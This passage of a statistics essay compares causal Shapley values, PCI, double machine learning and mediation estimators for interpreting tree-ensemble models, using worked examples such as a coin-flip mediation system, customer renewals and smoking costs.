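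| Contribution to the C-index | Ordinary | Asymmetric, genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| All gene variables | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| – expression of 500 genes | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| – molecular subtype | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| – stage as predicted from the genes | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Disease stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Gender, age and tumor site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Most of the rise from 0.023 to 0.130 comes from counting what the genes add to smaller sets of variables, which any Shapley value does regardless of causal order. The causal assumption accounts for the further rise from 0.130 to 0.173.

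That rise isn't evidence that genes act through stage. Both columns describe the same forest and the same patients, and the only change is the rule that genes come first. Gene expression can also change as a tumor advances, in which case some of the causation would run from stage to genes. More than half of the increase goes to the third gene variable, which van de Wiel and colleagues built by training another forest to predict stage from the genes.

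van de Wiel and colleagues also compare the genes' Shapley values across stages. The values differ more between stages in the asymmetric version, which they take as a sign that it captures more of the mediation. But the same pattern could appear if stage affected gene expression. An analyst who wrongly placed X before M in the fork would still give X 0.32, and X's share would still be higher, on average, in cases with M = 1.

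For a model with one gene variable, one stage variable and linear effects, they show that the gene's asymmetric Shapley value equals its total effect in a standard mediation analysis. They warn against interpreting the values causally without further assumptions. They did not use causal Shapley values because they didn't know whether hidden common causes explained the links between genes and variables such as age.

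*Causal SHAP*, a 2025 method, tries to estimate the missing causal information. Bucur writes in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* that it reweights Shapley values by causal strengths estimated from the data. In a system like the coin flips, the strength of X's effect on M depends on the direction of causation, which the data can't determine.

### Credit or responsibility?

Urbaniak and colleagues argue that Shapley values are the wrong tool for deciding which variable was responsible for an outcome. Their alternative, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), starts from a single case and a full causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise:

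1. Pick one or more suspected causes and, optionally, other variables to hold at their actual values.
2. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values.
3. Run it again with the same random noise but with the suspects at alternative values.
4. Take the distance between the second result and the actual outcome, and subtract the distance between the first result and the actual outcome.
5. Average over many draws of the noise, the alternative values and the choices in step 1.

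The comparison of the methods uses a mediation chain. X has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, M is X plus noise, and Y is M plus noise, with a noise variance of 0.1 at each step. In the case being explained, all three variables equal 1.

| Method | Score of X | Score of M |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| PCI | 0.249 | 0.283 |
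| PCI, with the third variable sometimes held fixed | 0.186 | 0.319 |

X and M get equal Shapley values because the best model predicts Y from M alone, and M's expected value when X = 1 is also 1, so whichever variable comes first gets the full 0.5. PCI gives M the higher score, but in its basic form this is only because restoring M removes the noise in M, while restoring X leaves that noise free to vary. If M copied X exactly, their PCI scores would also be equal.

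Holding the third variable fixed separates the roles more clearly. When the method holds M at its actual value, changing X no longer changes Y, which lowers X's average. Holding X fixed does not change M's effect. The two scores in the last row therefore come from different setups, and Urbaniak and colleagues call that comparison illustrative. They say that ranking M above X is a convention and that the opposite order would be equally principled.

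Two other criticisms of Shapley values are harder to dismiss. First, if all three variables equal their mean of 0.5, the prediction equals the average prediction and every Shapley value is zero, although X still acts on M and M on Y. PCI gives 0.154 to X and 0.189 to M in this case. Second, when the model predicts M from X and Y, Y has a causal Shapley value of 0.125, even though Y is a consequence of M. The correct graph doesn't reduce this value to zero, because the model uses Y.

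### Tree ensembles and computing cost

Causal Shapley values work with any model that returns predictions, so they can explain forests and boosted trees. The XGBoost model for bike rentals is an example for causal values, and the colorectal cancer forest is an example for asymmetric values. The package *shapr* (2025) offers both methods in R and Python. The user supplies a partial causal order and, for causal values, states which groups have hidden common causes.

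The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. With p features there are 2ᵖ possible sets S, more than a million for p = 20, and each needs an average over many filled-in cases. Heskes and colleagues report no running times, but they note that conditional and causal values can take considerably more computation than independent ones, because the software must sample from conditional distributions.

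Counting sets of known features instead of orders reduces the computation. With one group of genes, one stage variable and 12 other features, about 44 billion orders put the genes before stage, but they contain only 12,288 different sets. Van de Wiel and colleagues compute the weights for the sets directly and sample from the sets when there are too many. They also treat the 500 genes as one group, because 500 separate features would require too much computation.

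The analyst also needs a model of how the predictors depend on one another. Heskes and colleagues assumed a joint normal distribution, which would produce values such as M = 0.7 in the coin-flip system. van de Wiel and colleagues used trees and summarized the genes by ten components, which captured about half of their variation. An error in the model of the predictors changes the shares even if the graph and the forest are correct.

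Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (*Causal Integrated Gradients*, 2026) propose a faster method that follows a model's gradient along the causal graph. In their simulations it reduced running times from hours to minutes, and it handled data with up to 6,941 genes, where they considered causal Shapley values infeasible. But the method needs a differentiable model, and a forest isn't one, because its prediction changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

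PCI has not been run on a forest either, and a forest alone can't supply the causal model PCI needs. In Urbaniak and colleagues' benchmark, an exact search for causes reached its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables, while PCI continued to somewhere between 73 and 145.

### Wrong arrows, hidden causes and imperfect models

A wrong arrow in the causal graph can give X 0.32 when it should get zero. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal input would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise users to have an expert check that input. Another precaution is to repeat the analysis with several graphs. Bucur mentions that Banerjee and colleagues used three plausible graphs in their study of the spread of COVID-19.

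Michiels and colleagues tested their gradient method with wrong causal graphs. Removing or reversing arrows made the results worse, but adding false arrows did almost no harm. Asymmetric Shapley values may be more sensitive to false arrows. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 1 when exactly one of two independent coins shows heads. When the prediction is 1, each coin gets an attribution of 0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, while causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each.

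Hidden causes of the *outcome* are a separate problem, because the analyst's statement about hidden causes covers only the links between predictors. In the earlier example with an unmeasured U, M = X + U and Y = M + U + noise, so the best model is 2M − X. The total effects of X and M on Y are both 1. For a case with X = M = 1 and a baseline of zero, the shares are:

| Method | X | M |
|---|---|---|
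| Causal Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, X first | 1 | 0 |
| Do-Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X has no direct effect on Y, but causal Shapley values give it a direct share of −1, which cancels its indirect share of 1. Do-Shapley values avoid this error because they use the outcome itself. But they need the effect of setting M, and here we can't calculate that effect from the probabilities of X, M and Y without further assumptions, such as linear effects.

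An imperfect model causes a similar error without any hidden cause. Suppose a forest in the coin-flip system assigns some of M's effect to X and predicts 0.05 + 0.2X + 0.6M + 0.1W. Its expected squared error is 0.0915, barely above the minimum of 0.0875. For the case X = M = W = 1 and the correct graph, causal Shapley values now give X 0.22 and M 0.18. X ranks first, and 0.10 of its 0.22 counts as direct, although X has no arrow to Y. The graph covers only the predictors and doesn't show which of them have arrows to Y, so the method takes the direct part from the model.

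### Does a share predict the result of an intervention?

If the graph is correct, no variables are hidden and the model is ideal, X's causal Shapley value is 0.16. Setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 by 0.32, from its average of 0.5 to 0.82. If M is already fixed, setting X has no effect on Y. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, so neither experiment would produce it.

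This follows from the rule that the shares must add up, in this case to 0.45. Setting X, M or W to 1 on its own changes the probability from its average by 0.32, 0.40 and 0.05 respectively, a total of 0.77. The effects of X and M overlap because X works by changing M, so no additive split can give every variable its total effect.

The asymmetric version recovers X's total effect but not M's. X's share is 0.32 when X = 1 and −0.32 when X = 0, and the difference of 0.64 is its total effect. Setting M has the largest effect of any variable, but M's share is only 0.08 when X = 1 and M = 1, because that share is measured against the values M usually takes when X = 1.

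The causal version also depends on how many mediators the table contains. If X acts on Y through a chain of k mediators, each an exact copy of the variable before it, X and the mediators all receive equal shares of the credit. X gets half with one mediator and a fifth with four, although its total effect is the same. Measuring the mechanism in more detail would therefore lower the root cause's importance score.

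A ranking of features can still be useful when the sizes of their attributions are wrong. Michiels and colleagues simulated linear systems and compared each method's ranking with the true effects of setting each feature, given the values of the graph's root variables. For the root variables, causal Shapley values came close to the correct order, and conditional Shapley values did considerably worse. But the researchers gave the causal method the true equations for the predictors, which an analyst with real data wouldn't have.

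Sometimes the order of the variables depends on the question. The bank in Urbaniak and colleagues' example checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Alice has bad credit and no chance of a loan. With good credit her chance would be 18%, and as a man with bad credit it would be 4.5%. Causal Shapley values rank credit (0.174) above gender (0.107). Urbaniak and colleagues count this as a mistake, because the bank most likely never looked at her credit. PCI ranks gender (0.263) above credit (0.199). PCI's order is a more convincing explanation of why the bank rejected her, but the Shapley order is right for choosing the single change that would most improve her chances, although neither Shapley value gives the size of the improvement.

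## When should effects be estimated instead of ranked?

An analyst who needs to know how much changing one variable would change an outcome can estimate that effect instead of ranking variables. The analyst decides which of the variable's effects matters and uses trees only to adjust for other variables. Trees suit this because adjustment is a prediction problem. The analyst still has to choose which variables to adjust for, because trees can't identify them, and that choice determines which effect is estimated.

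### Choosing the predictors

In the X → M → Y ← W system, a regression of Y on X and W gives X a slope of 0.64. Adding M changes the slope to zero. Both slopes are correct, because the regression estimates the total effect of X when the mediators are left out and the direct effect when they are included. Pichler and Hartig's restricted models in the lung cancer simulation also depended on leaving out a variable, in that case a collider.

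Estimating a direct effect requires measuring more common causes than estimating a total effect. For the total effect, the table must include whatever influences both X and Y, including anything that influences both X and M. For the direct effect, it must also include whatever influences both M and Y. In the earlier system, a hidden factor U affects both M and Y. Regressing Y on X alone correctly gives the total effect of 1, but adding M gives X a slope of −1 instead of its direct effect of zero.

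### Why do customers renew?

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. The table has eight features but omits how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer runs into, both of which affect renewal. The researchers trained XGBoost to predict renewal and compared the SHAP values with the true effects. Discount, ad spend and bugs reported ranked highest, and the SHAP values for all three were misleading about their effects on renewal.

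| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | negative | small, positive | customers with less need get larger discounts; need is hidden |
| Ad spend | positive | none | ad spend follows usage and time since the last upgrade, both in the table |
| Bugs reported | positive | none | customers who need the product report more bugs; need is hidden |
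| Sales calls | positive, too small | positive | the model credits much of the effect to interactions, a mediator |
| Economy | about right | positive | none: it is independent of the other causes |

Sales calls are a case of partial mediation. Under the simulation's equations, one more call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27. Of that, 0.035 is direct, 0.105 passes through the customer's interactions with the company, and nearly all the rest passes through the customer's need for the product. When Dillon and colleagues refitted the model with sales calls as the only feature, the SHAP values came closer to the total effect. This works because the simulation assigns calls at random. Real salespeople choose whom to call, so a real analysis would have to adjust for the reasons behind their choices.

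### Double machine learning

Ad spend has a different problem, since everything that confounds it is in the table. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed a method for this situation. Let T be the variable whose effect the analyst wants, called the treatment, and C the control variables:

Y = θT + g(C) + noise

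T = m(C) + V

θ is the effect of T, and V is the part of T that the controls don't predict. An obvious approach is to learn g with a forest, subtract it from Y and regress the remainder on T. But a forest smooths, so it misses part of g. The missed part depends on C, as does T, and the regression credits some of it to T.

Double machine learning makes two predictions instead of one:

1. Predict the outcome from the controls and keep the errors, Ỹ.
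2. Predict the treatment from the controls and keep the errors, T̃.
3. Regress one set of errors on the other: θ̂ = Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃².

The bias now depends on the product of the two models' errors. With 10,000 cases, sampling error is on the order of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. An error of 0.05 in g alone could cause a bias much larger than that, whereas errors of 0.05 in both models multiply to 0.0025.

The method also needs cross-fitting. The analyst splits the data in half, trains the forests on one half, computes the prediction errors on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Otherwise each case's own noise influences its prediction, which can bias the estimate even when the predictions are very accurate. Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the method with random forests on simulated data, using a smooth function of a few variables that should have been easy for a forest.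 The obvious approach was badly biased, while double machine learning was approximately unbiased on the same data.

Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to ad spend, with the other seven features as controls, and correctly found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). But a large P-value is weak evidence of no effect when the treatment varies little independently of the controls. In the simulation, usage and the last upgrade determine ad spend except for a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99 that multiplies usage. Even if the treatment model captured everything except that random variation, the 95% interval for the slope with 10,000 customers would be roughly ±0.6, which is wide for an effect on a probability of renewal between 0 and 1.

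For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. The errors T̃ still reflect the customer's need for the product, because no column records it, and a better learner can't remove it. Dillon and colleagues recommend randomizing the treatment, or finding something that partly randomizes it. A company might email a random group of customers to encourage them to try a product, or compare customers just above and just below a revenue cutoff.

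They also suggest that controlling for a feature is generally safer when its role is unclear, because controlling tends to hide or split effects, while omitting a confounder creates spurious ones. That is reasonable for their graph but does not hold in general. In the system with the hidden U, controlling for M changes the estimated effect from +1 to −1.

The basic method estimates one average effect. *F-DACE* (2026), a decision-support system for retailers, allows the effect to vary between customers. It uses random forests for both predictions and then fits a *causal forest*, which finds the cases most relevant to a given customer and repeats the regression of errors on errors among them. The estimated effect is in the units of the outcome.

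### Splitting an effect in two

Mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through M. Write M(x) for the value the mediator would take if someone set the treatment to x, and Y(x, m) for the outcome if someone set both. Then

natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The two add up to the total effect. In the coin-flip system they are 0 and 0.64.

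When treatment and mediator interact, the total effect can be split into direct and indirect parts in more than one way. Suppose Y = 1 only if both X and M are 1, and X raises the probability that M = 1 from 0.1 to 0.9. The total effect is 0.9. By the formulas above, 0.1 is direct and 0.8 is indirect. An equally valid split holds the mediator at M(1) for the direct effect and the treatment at 0 for the indirect effect, which makes all 0.9 direct. Any claim that "89% of the effect is mediated" should therefore specify which split was used.

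Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025), in *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, set out the conditions for estimating these effects from data:

1. No hidden factor affects both the treatment and the mediator, or both the treatment and the outcome.
2. No hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, and neither does any variable that the treatment itself changes.
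3. Among people with the same controls, both treatments occur, and each mediator value occurs under both. This is called overlap.

Randomizing the treatment guarantees only condition 1. Condition 2 may not have held in the mortgage decomposition. If all three conditions hold, the two effects can be calculated with formulas like those in that study, and any flexible learner can estimate the conditional averages in the formulas.

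In *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis*, Liu, Williams and colleagues (2024) consider these conditions rarely met. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome a person would have if treated, but with the mediator at the value it would take without treatment. No experiment can put one person in both situations, so the assumption that links this quantity to the data cannot be tested. The assumption also fails whenever the treatment changes a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, even if the analyst has measured that variable.

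Several alternative definitions avoid this problem but have drawbacks. One assigns each person a mediator value drawn at random from the mediator's distribution under treatment or under no treatment. As Liu and colleagues note, the resulting indirect effect can be positive even if nobody experiences one. Suppose the treatment switches M on in half of all people, but M does nothing for them. In the other half, M would produce Y, but the treatment never switches it on. Random draws from the treated distribution give M to half of everyone, including half of those who respond to it, so the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. Liu and colleagues provide a double machine learning estimator that covers this definition, natural effects and four others, but the analyst must still choose the definition that fits the question.

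### How well do the estimators work?

Abécassis and colleagues compared five types of estimator on 21,600 simulated data sets, 200 for each of 108 settings. Each data set had 500, 1,000 or 10,000 cases and one or five mediators. Some settings added interactions that a linear model would miss, and some had poor overlap.

| Estimator | How it works | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient product | multiplies the treatment's effect on M by M's effect on Y | interactions in the outcome |
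| G-computation | predicts the outcome for each combination and averages | interactions in the outcome, with one binary mediator |
| Inverse probability weighting | reweights cases to make the groups comparable | interactions in the mediator; widest intervals |
| Multiply robust; double machine learning | combine outcome predictions with weights | poor overlap |

Nearly every method estimated the total effect well. The errors arose in dividing it into direct and indirect effects. An overestimate of the direct effect came with an equal underestimate of the indirect effect, so an accurate total does not show that the split is accurate.

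Replacing the linear models with random forests generally made G-computation and weighting worse. The two robust estimators stayed almost unbiased with forests, except when the mediators were continuous. Cross-fitting didn't improve the results. The simulated relationships were simple, which favors linear models, and the forests' errors shrank as samples grew. Still, the choice of estimator mattered more than how flexible a model it used.

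They then asked whether brain structure mediates the effects of 11 exposures on cognitive scores, using data from 32,498 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. For hypertension and obesity, a substantial part of the estimated effect passed through brain structure. A college degree had one of the largest total effects, but its indirect effect through brain structure was about zero. These estimates depend on the controls capturing every common cause, and the survey did not establish that the exposures came before the brain measurements.

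### Bayesian trees and the cost of smoking

Ting and Linero (2023), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, build the direct and indirect effects into the model itself:

M = μₘ(C) + τ(C) × T + noise

Y = μ(C) + ζ(C) × T + d(C) × M + noise

For a person with controls C, the direct effect is ζ(C) and the indirect effect is τ(C) × d(C), where each function is a sum of small trees. A Bayesian prior pulls these functions towards constants, so the estimated effects differ between people only if the data clearly support a difference. Shrinkage can also make the influence of confounders look like an effect of the treatment. To counter this, Ting and Linero add predictions of the treatment and the mediator as predictors, an approach similar to double machine learning.

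An analysis of a 2012 US survey used the model to study smoking and annual medical spending, with self-rated health as the mediator. In the raw data, non-smokers spent more. After adjustment, smoking raised spending through worse health and lowered it directly. These two effects nearly canceled, so the sign of the total effect was uncertain. A ranking by total effect would put smoking near the bottom, even though it affects spending in two opposing ways.

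The negative direct effect is doubtful. Ting and Linero attribute it to variables missing from the analysis. Illness may also lead people to quit, which would make current smokers look cheaper to treat. Smoking may affect body-mass index, one of the controls, in which case condition 2 fails.

In simulations based on the survey, the trees estimated individual effects more accurately than a linear model with interactions. When the tree model had generated the data, the trees' typical error for indirect effects was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the linear model. The trees' intervals were less dependable. When a regularized linear model had generated the data, their 95% intervals for direct effects contained the true value 88% of the time.

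### Testing for full mediation

If M carries the whole effect of X on Y, then X should not help predict Y once M and the controls are known. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) turns this into a formal test based on double machine learning. It proves that, when X is randomized and affects M, X is independent of Y given M and the controls if and only if M carries the whole effect and no hidden factor affects both M and Y. The proof assumes faithfulness and a known causal order.

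The simulations had 200 control variables, with 1,000 runs per setting, and used the lasso, a penalized linear regression, for the predictions. Forests could replace the lasso if they are accurate enough. The table gives the share of data sets in which the test rejected at the 5% level.

| Violation in the simulated data | 1,000 cases | 4,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| A direct effect, 20% of the total | 20.8% | 83.5% |
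| A hidden common cause of mediator and outcome | 28.2% | 73.6% |
| A hidden common cause of treatment and mediator | 5.6% | 4.9% |

With 1,000 cases, the test usually misses a direct effect of this size. No amount of data would reveal a hidden common cause of the treatment and the mediator. With such a cause in observational data, X could pass the test without affecting Y.

The test statistic can also miss a difference between treated and untreated cases. It estimates the average of Δ² plus the average of Δ, where Δ is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated cases with the same mediators and controls. A constant difference of −1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, the same as no difference, so an analyst should check that the result holds when the outcome's units change.

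In one of two experiments that Huber and colleagues reanalyzed, mothers in rural Pakistan who had received therapy for depression had more control over money seven years later. The proposed mediators were a grandmother living in the home and a better relationship with the husband. The test rejected for each mediator alone (p = 0.011 and 0.022) and for both together (p = 0.013). An earlier test by Kwon and Roth, which allows for hidden common causes of mediator and outcome, did not reject for the pair (p = 0.654). The two mediators may therefore carry the whole effect but share a hidden cause, such as resilience, with the outcome. There may also be a direct effect that Kwon and Roth's test missed.

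In the other experiment, Saudi husbands learned how many other men supported women working outside the home, and their wives later applied for more jobs. Kwon and Roth's test rejected the hypothesis that signing up for a job-matching service accounted for the whole effect (p = 0.020), as did the new test (p = 0.004).

### Chaining forests into a pathway

Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Random Forest Regression Feature Importance for Climate Impact Pathway Detection*, still use importance scores. As in GENIE3, the gene-network method, they fit a separate forest to predict each variable and use the importance scores as the strengths of the arrows into it. Here the predictors are earlier values of all the variables, and the scores are SHAP weights. The method keeps at most four arrows into each variable and drops those that are weak or unstable across repeated simulations. An analyst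 can then follow the remaining arrows from the source to the impact.

The first test of the method used four artificial series, in which W affects X and Y one step later, and X and Y affect Z one step after that. The method recovered every link. A single ranking for Z would favor X and Y without showing that W affects both, so the chain adds information by showing where the background variable fits.

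The SHAP-weighted graph doesn't show the size or direction of an effect. In the artificial equations, W lowers Z by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 through Y and raises it by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 through X, for a net effect of −0.15 after two steps. The SHAP weights are all positive, so the graph can't show that the two routes oppose each other. The weights also distort relative strength. X depends on its own past with a coefficient of 0.8 and on W with a coefficient of 0.5, but the forest's weights were 0.243 and 0.027, a ratio of 9 to 1. Because X varies about twice as much as W, the ideal linear model would give a ratio of 3.5 to 1.

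Brown and colleagues mainly applied the method to five pairs of climate simulations, with and without the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. According to physics, volcanic particles change the longwave radiation balance, which warms the stratosphere. Using global averages, they found both steps, with weights of 0.0014 and 0.0001. They also found an arrow from temperature back to radiation, with a weight of 0.0016, stronger than either expected step. When they analyzed two latitude bands separately, the step from radiation to temperature disappeared.

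Brown and colleagues suspect that missing variables such as wind produce the backward arrows, and they describe the links as correlative, not causal. The paired simulations do contain causal information, because the difference between a run with the eruption and one without it is the eruption's total effect on each variable. Brown and colleagues use the forests to infer the steps in between, and this inference is subject to the same problems of masking and missing causes as any other ranking.

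### Learning the graph from the data

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the arrows themselves. Many assume faithfulness and work backwards from the independences in the data to the chains, forks and colliders that could have produced them. For the coin-flip data, with no hidden causes:

1. Start with a link between every pair of variables.
2. Remove X–W and M–W, because each pair is independent.
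3. Remove X–Y, because X and Y are independent given M.
4. The links X–M, M–Y and W–Y remain. M and W are independent without controlling for Y, so Y is a collider, and the arrows run M → Y ← W.
5. Leave X–M without a direction, because both directions fit.

The undirected link doesn't matter for a policy on M, because M has the same effect in both remaining graphs. But it leaves open whether a policy on X would change the outcome.

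With limited data, the algorithm may miss the weakest link. The correlation between W and Y is only 0.1, so a test at the 5% level detects it in about 29% of samples of 200 cases and 89% of samples of 1,000. If the test misses it, the algorithm removes the W–Y link, which is the only evidence that Y is a collider. The algorithm can then no longer determine the direction of the arrow between M and Y. Algorithms that run many tests can base later decisions on an early mistake like this.

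A single test can require a lot of data when there are many controls. In simulations by Huber and colleagues, the test missed moderate violations most of the time at 1,000 cases. The poor results of many DREAM3 teams suggest that recovering a whole gene network is harder still, though not all of them used discovery algorithms of this kind.

Some errors remain even with more data. If M is recorded with errors, the algorithm will keep the link X–Y in a large sample and report X as a direct cause, for the same reason that X gains conditional importance. When opposing routes nearly cancel, like those in the smoking study, a test may find no association, and the algorithm will then remove a link that exists. A discovered graph is therefore most useful as a list of candidates to check against time order, experiments and subject knowledge.

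### One table, three purposes

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 cases of X, M, W and Y from the coin-flip system and knows that X came before M and M before Y. The right analysis depends on what someone plans to do with the results.

| Purpose | Predictors | Expected result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on X | X and W | effect of 0.64 ± 0.05 | no hidden common cause of X and M, or of X and Y |
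| Policy on M | M, X and W | effect of 0.80 ± 0.06 | no hidden common cause of M and Y |
| Prediction only | M, X and W | squared error of 0.0875 at best | new cases resemble the old ones |

To evaluate a policy that changes X, the analyst leaves M out, because including it would reduce the estimate to zero and make a useful policy look worthless. W is independent of X, so it isn't needed to avoid bias, but it explains some of the variation in Y.

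For a policy on M, X belongs in the model because it comes before M and might also affect Y directly. In this example X has no direct effect, so including it only widens the interval, from ±0.04 to ±0.06. That small loss of precision is worth accepting to protect against confounding by X. An unmeasured common cause of M and Y would bias the estimate for M but not the estimate for X.

The choice of policy depends on how many people each one reaches as well as on the size of the effect. Setting X to 1 for everyone raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.50 to 0.82, and setting M to 1 for everyone raises it to 0.90. But if a program on M reaches only half of the people who lack it, the probability rises to 0.70, so a policy that sets X to 1 for everyone does better.

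An analyst who only needs predictions can give a forest all three columns and tune it for accuracy without knowing the causal arrows. The arrows matter when someone intervenes. If a policy sets M to 1 for everyone, an ideal model that uses M and W correctly predicts an average of 0.90, but a model that uses only X and W still predicts 0.50 because X no longer carries any information about M.
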